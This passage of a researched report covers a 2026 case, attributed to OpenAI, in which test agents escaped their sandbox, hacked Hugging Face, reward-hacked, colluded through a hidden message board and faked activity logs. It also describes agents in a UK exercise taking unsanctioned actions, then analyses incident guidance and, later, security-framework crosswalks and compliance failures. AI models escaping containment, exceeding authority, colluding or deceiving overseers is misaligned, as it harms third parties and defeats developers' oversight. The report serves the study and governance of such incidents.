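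The incident caused serious harm, but nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

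Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without outside help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and described the model involved as "still not known" (Willison, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

### Why it counts as misalignment

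OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

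Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They continued because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then returned to the goal of finding a solution, so this was not a simple mistake caused by missing information. The agents also showed two of the three narrower behaviours. They sought power by collecting credentials and administrator rights far beyond what their tasks needed, and they behaved deceptively by faking parts of their activity logs, a finding that Mission Local attributes to METR.

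Goal misgeneralisation is harder to establish. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the cheating, whereas in CoinRun the reward was correct and the agent still learned the wrong goal. But OpenAI believes the secret communication came from training in which agents were allowed to work together. That is closer to misgeneralisation, because the agents carried a behaviour into a setting where it was no longer acceptable.

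Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour independently, but agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

### Other incidents in 2026

An agent can also exceed its authority without escaping containment. The UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs (about 8 per cent), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls the OpenAI case a "containment failure" and this one an "authority failure", because here the agents used access they already had to do things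 nobody had authorised.

OpenAI disclosed six cases of misalignment in September 2026. That month it also confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. The agents made about 18,000 posts over two months, which outside researchers discovered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Other developers have had similar problems. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Anthropic, Google and Meta have all said their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Many researchers at these companies think there could have been hundreds or thousands of such escapes over the summer.

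### What US agencies mean by a control incident

The US government responded in October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies define "super intelligence (SI) agents" as little more than a generative model with software that lets it use tools, so even a shop's refund agent would qualify. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to businesses that use such agents.

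A control incident has three elements:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to set the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit.

In a footnote, the agencies treat an agent's action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model. They therefore don't consider the attack the primary cause of a control incident, even if the agent does the same damage as a misaligned one.

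The agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The same event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems. But a control incident can also involve no hacking, as when an agent moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation.

The agencies also define a near miss, in which a control incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but did not occur. On 8 May, an agent at OpenAI tried to get around the block on internet access and failed. A company that recorded near misses would have had a reason to investigate two months before the attack.

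NSA (2026) gives a looser definition in its press release, which describes actions with "real-world impacts" that are "outside of the user's intent". The guidance itself doesn't require any effect on outsiders, so an agent that disabled its monitor during a test could cause a control incident. Someone who had read only the press release might not record it.

### The ten practices

The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. OpenAI's account shows why each stage matters.

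| Stage | Practices | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build readiness to respond. | Agents in separate tests shared a login and could leave messages on the same server |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | One team saw the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know its significance |
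| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Staff traced an alert to the agents on 27 June but let the test continue |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on 8 July |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended |

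Several details of the first practice fit the July case closely. The agencies tell operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels, to use computing environments only once where possible, and to look for places where agents could leave messages or copies of a model's weights. They also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently. This assumption is useful because a developer that regards its agents as harmless may leave weaknesses that it would fix if it expected a hacker.

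The second practice includes drills, partnerships with independent auditors, and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Johnson also reports that the agencies want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart work, and that they caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading developers now depend almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because there is too much data for people to read.

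### Six classifications of one attack

| Framework | Closest category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | An adversary's techniques, such as using stolen credentials | Some steps match, but the analyst has to treat the agents as the adversary |
| OWASP list for agents | Rogue Agents (ASI10) | The behaviour matches, but the agents were not "malicious or compromised" in the usual sense |
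| Cybersecurity incident in US law | An incident at Hugging Face and another at OpenAI | It fits both, but the category does not separate agents from human intruders |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, with loss of control as the underlying risk | The event matches, but the duty to report may not cover an unreleased model |
| California's SB 53 | None, according to the state | The harm was too small, although the deception clause leaves some doubt |
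| US guidance of October 2026 | Control incident | It fits, and the category records that nobody directed the attack |

Security teams could use ATLAS and the legal definition without knowing that the intruder was an AI. This was an advantage for Hugging Face, which had to stop the attack before anyone knew its source. The definition in US law covers violations of security policies and any event that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority", so it includes both the crash of OpenAI's server and the break-in at Hugging Face. But a database of such incidents would not show how many began with a misaligned agent unless it recorded the cause separately.

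Among the security lists, OWASP's ASI10 category comes closest to describing the July incident. Its examples include collusion and reward hacking, both of which occurred. But none of the three causes it lists explains the incident well, because OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training.

### Did the law require a report?

The EU Code gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked its models to the attack around 20 July, so the deadline, if it applied, would have been about 25 July. But Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and that its duty to report serious incidents also depends on the model being on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that led the attack. The exemption would be harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on sale in the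 EU.

OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the European Commission, but neither has said publicly which duty the report was filed under, and the Commission would not say when it arrived. The Next Web argues that such a case has no obvious reporting deadline because nothing was stolen and no one has demonstrated measurable harm, even though the agents were doing something their developer had never intended.

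Whether the July attack counts as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53 is less clear than the state suggested. Three of the law's four types of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the attack does not qualify under them. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, and faked activity logs look like an example. The law excludes tests designed to elicit that deception. KQED says the exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test, ExploitGym, is designed to measure hacking ability.

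The deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which would be difficult to prove. Still, the state's explanation does not address deception of the developer, which is a separate ground for a report. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law does not aim to require a report whenever an AI company has a cybersecurity incident. The state may not have known about the faked logs, because the official who said the attack fell below the threshold spoke on 10 August, before METR and Redwood published their findings.

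The US guidance explicitly covers incidents during development and testing, which neither law handles well. But the guidance is voluntary, so a developer that followed the law and ignored the guidance could have kept a similar attack secret unless the victim traced it.

### When someone else gives the instruction

Suppose an email assistant reads a message with a hidden instruction to send out a company's files, and does so. This is a cybersecurity incident, and on OWASP's list it would be a goal hijack. It is not a control incident under the US definition because an adversary directed the action. The distinction makes sense because an attacked agent and a misaligned one need different fixes.

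The classification is harder if the agent goes further than the attacker asked. The hidden text might request one file, and the agent might get it by creating an administrator account, which nobody told it to do. The agencies exclude prompt injection only when it is the primary cause, so an investigator could reasonably record the leaked file as the result of an attack and the new account as a control incident.

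The July attack is harder to classify because the agents were giving instructions to each other. When one agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. If the second agent was an "adversarial source", anything the first did in response was instructed and would fall outside the definition. It makes more sense to judge the group as a whole. The agencies refer to "one or more" agents, and no person or outside attacker had directed this group.

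As with OWASP's rogue agents, a team should contain the agent before classifying the incident, especially if the classification determines whether the company tells anyone about it.

### When the task is vague

Suppose a shop tells its refund agent to clear all complaints by Friday, and the agent refunds every customer, including those who had only asked about delivery. The shop directed the result but not the method. The words "explicit or implicit" help classify this case, since no shop means to refund everyone who writes in. But implicit limits are easy to dispute afterwards, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could say the agent had only followed instructions.

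The UK exercise is easier to judge because people who run a security test do not implicitly approve an attempt to put malicious code into a public project. OpenAI likewise told its agents to hack, but only within the test. In both cases, the agents exceeded a limit that any reasonable operator would recognise, so their actions count as uninstructed even though their task was to attack something.

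The agencies reduce the problem by telling operators to give agents clear instructions about a task's scope and any restrictions. Bhushan goes further, proposing that each action carry a record of who authorised it and that an agent passing work to another never pass on more authority than it has. Investigators could then check what someone had approved instead of guessing. Such records would help less with the refund agent, because the shop's approval was vague.

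The agencies also ask organisations to set their own severity criteria for what counts as "significant", and leave a common scoring system for future work. A company could set its threshold so high that it had very few incidents to report.

The definition excludes some misalignment, such as the CoinRun agent running past the coin, because the agent broke no rule. The forged invoices in the *Tmax* case would count only if an investigator treated honest reporting as an implicit policy and considered the forgery significant. On the coverage scale, the guidance scores at least 3 for power-seeking, because it tells operators to restrict an agent's access and block ways for it to persist or copy itself. It scores at least 1 for deceptive behaviour and goal misgeneralisation, because its broad concern with systems that "do not act as intended" implies both.

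### The organisations that agents attack

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from them, but those steps depend on the developer, and the guidance is written for the organisation that runs the agent. Hugging Face was the victim, and it had to detect the attack, shut it down and warn the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

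A victim can still use ordinary cybersecurity guidance, and the government is adding to it. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA has issued advice on defending against such intrusions. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) lists an update to NIST's general incident response guidelines as future work. The workshop considered unintended actions by AI systems as well as attacks and misuse.

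Better defences would not help a victim find out which developer's agent had broken in. The victim needs to know this because the developer can stop every copy of the agent, while the victim can only block the copies it finds. A large company with a security team may be able to keep blocking them until the developer notices, but nobody monitors a dormant wiki, and OpenAI's agents used one for two months.

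## How do crosswalks between security frameworks hide gaps?

No single framework covers every risk, so organisations often follow several and compare them using crosswalks, which are tables that link items in one framework to items in another. Crosswalks can save a lot of work, but many record only that two items have something in common, so anyone who counts the links can badly overestimate how much of one framework they meet by following another. Ordinary cybersecurity has used crosswalks for longer than AI security has, and the agencies that publish its crosswalks attach detailed warnings.

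### One body of evidence for several audits

A bank may have to satisfy an information security standard, the payment card industry's rules and an EU law on digital resilience, each with its own audit. Much of the evidence is the same. Lethaby's *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks* gives the example of account management, a control in NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53. He writes that a bank that can show how this control serves all three frameworks can cut its preparation from weeks to days. His open-source project, Open Security Architecture, publishes 8,604 links between SP 800-53 and 21 frameworks so that companies don't each have to build the same spreadsheets.

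Crosswalks also help a company work out what a new law adds to its existing duties. Lethaby reports that SP 800-53 covers 78 per cent of the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive on average, and he lists the main gaps, such as management accountability. The company can use that list to plan its work. The percentage is less informative because it averages expert judgements about how well SP 800-53 covers each clause.

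### What a link can mean

NIST's guidance on mapping, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), points out that many mappings do not show how two items are related. If a table links "identity governance" in one standard to "account management" in another, the two might be equivalent, one might be part of the other, or they might only overlap. NIST calls this simplest style of mapping a concept crosswalk. It helps readers find more on a topic, but it cannot show that meeting one item means meeting the other.

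A supportive mapping records how one item helps to achieve another. The main relationships are "supports" and "is supported by", and a mapper can add whether the supporting item is one example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite for it. Other labels mark items that are identical in wording, equivalent in meaning, contrary or unrelated. This gives more information than a plain crosswalk, but "supports" still applies to items that achieve only part of the goal.

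A set theory mapping treats each item as a set of demands and compares the sets. Suppose a firm already meets an item in standard B and wants to know whether it also meets a requirement in standard A.

| Relationship of A's requirement to B's item | Meaning | What meeting B's item shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both ask for the same thing | The firm meets A's requirement |
| Subset | B's item contains everything in A's requirement, and more | The firm meets A's requirement |
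| Superset | A's requirement contains everything in B's item, and more | The firm meets part of A's requirement |
| Intersects | They overlap, but each contains something the other lacks | The firm meets part of A's requirement |
| No relationship | They do not overlap | Nothing |

The mapper must also state whether the comparison is based on the items' wording, their meaning, or the result of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST items on managing credentials that are almost identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The items intersect if the mapper compares their wording. If the mapper compares their meaning, they are equal if both documents use the two words for the same people, but the "users" item is a subset of the other if "users" is the narrower term.

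Deleting the relationship types turns a richer mapping into a plain crosswalk, but restoring them requires comparing the items again.

### From 90 per cent to 30 per cent

Suppose standard A has ten requirements, and a firm that already meets standard B wants to know how many of them it has covered. Nine of the ten have a link to an item in B, so a dashboard that counts links shows 9 ÷ 10, or 90 per cent. A set theory mapping gives more detail:

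| Relationship to an item in B | Requirements in A | Certainly met? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | Yes |
| Subset | 1 | Yes |
| Intersects | 6 | No |
| No relationship | 1 | No |

Only the equal and subset links guarantee that the firm meets a requirement, so it can be sure of meeting (2 + 1) ÷ 10, or 30 per cent, of them. One of the six intersecting requirements might be to log administrators' logins and review the logs every week. The linked item in B might be to log every login and keep the logs for a year. Both involve recording administrators' logins, but the firm could meet B without anyone reading the logs.

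The 30 per cent is a minimum, because the firm may review its logs anyway and several items in B may together cover a requirement that none of them covers alone. For example, a requirement might contain demands 1 and 2, while one item in B contains demands 1 and 3 and another contains demands 2 and 4. Each item only intersects with the requirement, but a firm that meets both items meets the whole requirement. The true share could be anywhere from 30 to 100 per cent, so the firm has seven requirements left to check, whereas the dashboard suggests that it has one.

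Even the 30 per cent figure assumes that the firm applies both standards to the same systems. An equal link is little help if A applies to the whole company but the audit for B covered only the head office.

Real mappings show the same effect. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 — SP 800-53 Coverage* rates how well the NIST catalogue covers each of 117 clauses in ISO's information security standard. Every clause receives some credit, so counting links would give 100 per cent coverage, but the average rating is 84.5 per cent. Only 78 clauses, or two-thirds, have "full" coverage, which means a rating of 85 per cent or higher.

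NIST publishes its own mapping between the two documents, but on the web page for *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), it warns users not to "assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables", because analysis of relationships can be subjective. In an earlier edition, NIST used an asterisk to mark controls that did not fully satisfy the ones they were linked to, so a spreadsheet that dropped the asterisk would have hidden those gaps. For example, one NIST control had three parts, and the corresponding ISO control, on defining responsibilities, addressed only one of them.

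### What disappears when people read in one direction

A crosswalk organised by the items of framework A has a row for each of them, but it may omit items of framework B that have no counterpart in A. If B has 25 items and the table mentions 9, a reader won't see the other 16. This matters a great deal to a firm that meets A and uses the table to judge how much of B it has covered, but not to a firm that meets B and wants to know about A.

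Coverage can differ greatly between the two directions when one framework is much longer than the other. The Art of Service, a compliance vendor, calculates in *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 covers 84.9% of ISO 27001:2022* that a company with evidence for the NIST catalogue has already covered 79 of 93 ISO controls. In the other direction, its *ISO 27001:2022 covers 16.1% of NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* counts only 163 of 1,014 NIST controls as covered. But a third page on the vendor's website, *ISO 27001:2022 vs NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, advertises "100% coverage" and no gaps for the same ISO-to-NIST comparison, then mentions 35 gaps further down.

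The *HIPAA Security Rule Crosswalk to NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, published in February 2016 by the Office for Civil Rights at the US health department (HHS), is an official example. It links the Security Rule to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The Security Rule, which the office enforces under the health privacy law HIPAA, requires hospitals and others to protect electronic health information. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations of any kind, divided into functions, categories and subcategories.

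Every administrative, physical and technical safeguard in the rule is linked to at least one subcategory, but the HHS Office for Civil Rights explicitly warns against concluding from this that a hospital following the framework necessarily complies with the rule. According to a footnote, other parts of the rule, such as specific documentation and organisational requirements, do not map to the framework. But the table cites the sections containing those requirements beside many of the subcategories, so a reader who missed the footnote could easily think the framework covers them.

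There are also gaps in the other direction, where the framework includes something the rule does not specifically require. The framework includes receiving threat information from sharing forums, which the crosswalk marks as having "no direct analog" in the rule. The gap is harder to see in two other rows, which cover managing public relations and repairing an organisation's reputation after an incident. The crosswalk links both to the rule's section on security incidents, although according to another footnote the rule does not specifically require either. A dashboard that counted links would still give a HIPAA-compliant hospital credit for both.

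A warning can also be hard to reconcile with a document's main finding. *Mapping HIPAA to CRR* (2018) compares the HIPAA Security Rule with the Cyber Resilience Review, a questionnaire for assessing an organisation's resilience. It concludes that the review provides "complete coverage" of the rule and that organisations can use the review as an indication of compliance, but it also warns that the mapping does not imply or guarantee compliance. These statements are compatible if "coverage" means that the review has questions on every subject in the rule, but a busy manager is more likely to remember "complete coverage" than the warning.

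### Why links do not chain

Suppose one item requires a company to encrypt its data and back it up, a second requires it to back up its data and test the backups, and a third requires it to test the backups and appoint a recovery manager. The first two both require backups, and the last two both require testing them, but the first and third have no requirement in common. A company could do everything in the first without starting on the third.

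In set theory, equal and subset relationships chain, so if everything in A is in B and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. Crosswalk mappings chain this way only if the mappers compared the items on the same basis. If one compared wording and the other compared results, the conclusion may not follow.

Chaining links is very tempting because many mappings connect to the same central document. A NIST tool finds pairs of items in two documents that link to the same item in a third. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can shorten a comparison of SP 800-171, another set of NIST security requirements, with the Cybersecurity Framework. One requirement in SP 800-171 links to a control in SP 800-53, and that control links to four subcategories of the framework. An analyst can start with those four instead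 of reading the whole framework.

Keller and colleagues call such inferred relationships non-authoritative and intend them only as a starting point. They warn that implementing one item does not necessarily implement the other, and that even an "equal" relationship does not imply compliance. The items may differ greatly in their level of detail. One may call for an organisation to manage its users' credentials, while the other specifies how a system must authenticate people to a piece of encryption equipment.

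Published tables can lead readers to chain mappings together without any special tool. The HIPAA crosswalk lists the rule beside ISO 27001 and several other standards in the same cell, and the HHS Office for Civil Rights notes that users can easily combine the mapping with similar ones. Lethaby's account management example also depends on a hub. The control may well serve three frameworks, but a company certified under one of them has not necessarily done what the other two require.

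### When a framework changes

When a standard is revised, a link can become inaccurate but stay in the table. In the worked example, suppose a new edition of standard A adds a demand to one of the two requirements that were equal to an item in B. That requirement is now a superset of the item, so the certain share falls from 30 to 20 per cent. The dashboard still shows 90 per cent because the requirement still has a link.

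The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory cybersecurity standards for the electricity grid, has had to replace its mapping between those standards and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A working group made the first mapping in 2014. According to NERC (2021), the standards and the framework both changed after that, so NERC and NIST produced a new mapping in 2020, based on version 1.1 of the framework. The government's data catalogue now labels the 2020 mapping "THIS DATASET IS OBSOLETE", and NIST directs users to a replacement.

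But the replacement is also based on version 1.1, according to NIST's record (2024). NIST issued the replacement in April 2024, two months after publishing version 2.0 of the framework. In February, NIST had added a note to a paper by Marron, Gopstein and Bogle (2021) about the mapping, saying that it refers to version 1.1. The note is useful, but a company that has copied the links into its own software may never see it.

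Minor releases can also make a crosswalk out of date. In August 2025, NIST added one control and two control enhancements to SP 800-53 in a minor release. A mapping made before then cannot include them, and a dashboard that uses the old total will not count them as missing. The HIPAA crosswalk is based on the 2014 edition of the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST has published a newer mapping in its guide to the Security Rule, according to HIPAA Guide's *NIST Releases Final HIPAA Security Rule Implementation Guide*.

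### The dispute over the electricity grid

The grid standards also show what happens when people try to settle an argument with a mapping. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the standards with the Cybersecurity Framework. Instead of recording links, it graded how fully the standards addressed each category. These are the results for the 12 categories under two of the framework's five functions, from GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019):

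| Grade | Number of categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully addressed | 1 | Identity management and access control |
| Substantially addressed | 2 | Risk assessment |
| Partially addressed | 7 | Data security, asset management |
| Not addressed | 2 | Risk management strategy |

A plain crosswalk would show ten of the 12 categories as covered, but the standards fully addressed only one.

GAO recommended that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves the grid standards, consider changes to them. In June 2020, FERC opened an inquiry (FERC, 2025). Its staff had identified possible weaknesses in three areas: data security, detection of unusual events, and mitigation of incidents. NERC replied that August, in *Joint Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, that its mapping linked all three to existing requirements and showed "significant alignment".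 It conceded that the framework and the grid standards would not overlap completely, because the framework is voluntary guidance and the standards are enforceable rules.

The links could not show whether the requirements went far enough. One subcategory calls for enough capacity to keep data available, and FERC was concerned about information that operators need to restore the grid. NERC cited a relevant rule on backing up such information, but it applies only to systems with a medium or high impact on the grid. NERC gave a stronger answer when FERC questioned whether the standards covered unusual events on low-impact systems. It cited a rule that requires operators of those systems to identify, classify and respond to incidents.

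FERC evidently thought something was missing from the standards, even though the mapping showed significant alignment. After reviewing the comments, it told NERC to write requirements for monitoring activity inside networks, to bring the standards closer to the framework. NERC submitted the new standard in June 2024, according to GAO. FERC withdrew the inquiry a year later, and Miller, in *FERC Quietly Closes The Books on RM20-12-000*, says newer standards are addressing FERC's concerns.

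### Documented harms and argued ones

Some harms of crosswalks are well documented. Vendors publish conflicting coverage figures, official mappings fall behind the documents they describe, and different people mapping the same documents produce different links. Keller and colleagues describe the manual comparisons that preceded NIST's catalogue of mappings as laborious and error-prone, with a lot of duplicated effort. The grid case shows that a regulator and a standards body can disagree about coverage even with a detailed mapping.

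The more serious claim is that crosswalks give organisations false confidence, so they leave real weaknesses open. This is plausible, and the agencies' repeated warnings suggest that they expect readers to make the mistake. But none of these cases links a breach, a fine or a failed audit to a crosswalk. A breach would also be hard to attribute to one, because investigators would have to establish both which control was missing and why the organisation believed it was in place.

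### How to make a crosswalk harder to misread

Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to write down who will use the mapping, why, which direction it runs and how exhaustive it is. They also recommend justifying each link, asking other experts to review a sample, and checking the items in the opposite direction. NERC's 2020 mapping already did some of this, with tables in both directions and a justification for every link.

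More detailed crosswalks take longer to make. Scarfone and colleagues note that mapping 1,000 low-level items may be impractical and that a table with every weak relationship would lose its value, so they recommend recording the strongest direct relationships. This is sensible, but a blank cell may then mean either a weak relationship or none, so readers need to know the mapper's rule for including relationships.

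Firms could improve their dashboards with little effort once a mapping includes relationship types. In the worked example, a dashboard could show three requirements as met, six as partly overlapping and one as having no link, so the firm would know which seven to check.

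## When does compliance with a security standard fail to bring security?

Crosswalk errors can make a company overestimate how much of a standard it meets. Even a company that meets every requirement can be insecure, and research on ordinary cybersecurity suggests three reasons.

| Failure | What happens | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard omits the problem | A company does everything the standard asks, and the weakness remains | Rules on restoring data do not require anyone to check the backup first | A better standard |
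| The audit misses the problem | The standard forbids the weakness, but the assessor passes it | A scanning service certifies a shop whose database is open to the internet | Better tests and closer supervision of assessors |
| The organisation meets the wording but not the purpose | Staff do what will satisfy an auditor and little more | A company repairs known weaknesses only in the weeks before an inspection | Different incentives |

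### Three standards, read line by line

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for problems that could arise in an organisation that followed a security standard to the letter and did nothing else. They read three US standards line by line: the tax authority's rules for protecting taxpayer data (IRS Publication 1075), the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and one of NERC's standards for the electricity grid. They kept a problem only if everyone who had read that standard agreed on it.

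Four outside experts then assessed about a third of the problems. Two were officials at New York City Cyber Command, who compared the tax rules with a network they controlled. One came from a member organisation of the payment card council, and one had helped write many of the grid standards. All four had seen auditors use these documents as checklists.

| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Assessed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
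|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP-007-6 | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Stevens and colleagues describe the 36 confirmed problems as present in the experts' own environments, but their definition of "confirmed" also includes problems that an expert had seen before. They called a problem "plausible" if the expert had not seen it but thought it could occur in another organisation.

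These results are worrying because one confirmed weakness can be enough for an attacker. But they do not show what share of all 148 problems is real, since the researchers deliberately gave the experts most of the high-risk problems. The researchers also found the experts by contacting about 20 people they knew professionally, according to a companion paper, *How to Hack Compliance*. On the other hand, the experts worked in compliance and had some reason to defend the standards.

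Two problems in the tax rules show how an omission can matter:

- After an intrusion, technicians may restore a system from a backup without checking it. If the attacker was already inside when someone made the backup, restoring it lets the attacker back in.
- An organisation may remove the protections from taxpayer data if it replaces the IRS's copy with identical information from another source. The data is just as sensitive as before. The researchers rated this risk "extremely high".

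The New York officials rejected two other findings because their organisation did more than the rules required. For example, the rules do not protect the names of a taxpayer's spouse and dependants, but the city encrypts whole tax records. An organisation that relied on the rules alone would leave those names unprotected.

Some rules had also become harmful with age. Publication 1075 required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write them down near their desks. That rule was in a section copied from older versions of NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue NIST had since updated twice. The same section contained about half of the problems in Publication 1075.

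### Nowhere to report a faulty standard

None of the three standards had a clear channel for reporting security problems. Stevens and colleagues contacted the IRS nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The US government's computer emergency team told them that the main public catalogue of security flaws covers specific pieces of software, and MITRE, which runs the catalogue, said compliance documents were outside its responsibility. Several staff at the Department of Homeland Security wanted to help, but the department's external affairs office told them to stop communicating with the researchers.

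The payment card council was more responsive and extended the next version of its standard, PCI DSS, to the whole network. The earlier version had applied only to the part of a network that holds card data, so a company could pass with no security elsewhere, and an attacker could enter through a neighbouring system. The grid expert promised to raise the findings at future revisions, but expected the next one to be years away.

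### Scanners that passed a broken shop

The payment card industry also provides good evidence of the second failure. Most online shops fill in a questionnaire and pay a scanning service to test their website remotely every three months, but never have an on-site audit.

For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a fake online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect. They hired six scanning services, four of them officially approved. After each scan, they fixed only what the service told them to fix, and they repeated this until the service certified the shop.

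| Scanning service | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, best result | 21 | 7 |
| Approved | 16 | 15 |
| Two approved services that share a scanner | 17 | 18 |
| Not approved | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved | 7 | 25 |

Some flaws survived because the six scanners missed them, and others survived even after being found. None of the six detected that customers' login details could travel over an unencrypted connection. All six reported that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which is an automatic failure under the industry's scanning guidelines, but only two required a repair. The rules already forbade both flaws, so stricter wording would not have helped.

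Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real shopping and payment sites for 17 of the flaws, using tests that would not disrupt the sites. They found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They could not see the sites' certificates, but assumed that most had passed a scan, because banks require one. If some had not, the banks were failing to enforce that requirement.

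Scanning services have a reason to be lenient, since the shops they scan pay them and a strict service may lose customers. The payment card council limits this by warning services or removing them from its approved list, and it keeps changing its tests so that services cannot prepare for them. But remote scans can check only a small part of what a shop says about itself. The most detailed questionnaire has 340 questions, and a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of them.

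### Certified equipment with trivial flaws

Product certificates can be just as misleading. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) examined 45 families of industrial equipment from ten vendors, including controllers used in water treatment, oil and gas, and power generation. Every family had at least one trivial vulnerability, although 74 per cent of the products held at least one security certificate. The paper reports 53 weaknesses in total. Some products sent passwords unencrypted or had them permanently built in.

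The researchers give three explanations:

- **Shallow tests.** Assessors often check that a security feature exists, not that it works. They might see a login screen and record that the product requires a password. If only the operator's computer checks the password, an attacker can skip the screen and send commands straight to the device.
- **Narrow scope.** A certificate may cover only some components. Assessors often leave out a vendor's private communication protocols, because without the source code they would have to work out how those protocols operate.
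- **Vague definitions.** The main industrial standard, IEC 62443, sets its levels by the attacker a product should withstand, using phrases such as "moderate resources". The researchers ask which level would cover a capable teenager with free software and a few spare weeks.

The third explanation is a fault in the standard, while the first two mostly concern the audit. Wetzels and colleagues conclude that products failed even on matters the standards cover. Some certificates may still have been accurate, because the lowest level requires protection only against unintentional misuse. A buyer who saw the certificate but not the level could easily expect more protection. The vendors also disputed some findings, and more than ten disagreements remained unresolved.

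### Meeting the wording but not the purpose

The third failure often stems from penalties. NERC can fine a company up to $1 million a day for a violation, and it can fine companies even for problems they report themselves. The grid expert told Stevens and colleagues that this discourages companies from looking for weaknesses. He also said that most are unwilling to collect their logs on a separate system, partly because each extra device could bring more fines. The standard requires them to keep only 90 days of logs, although some intruders stay hidden for years.

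PCI DSS created a similar incentive on a smaller scale. It required extra checks of automated monitoring, but only at companies that had chosen to install it, so a company could avoid the checks by not installing it. Vague wording also leaves room for evasion. Publication 1075 called for a review of access policies after a "significant change" without defining the term or naming a reviewer, so a recruiter with no security training could have done the review.

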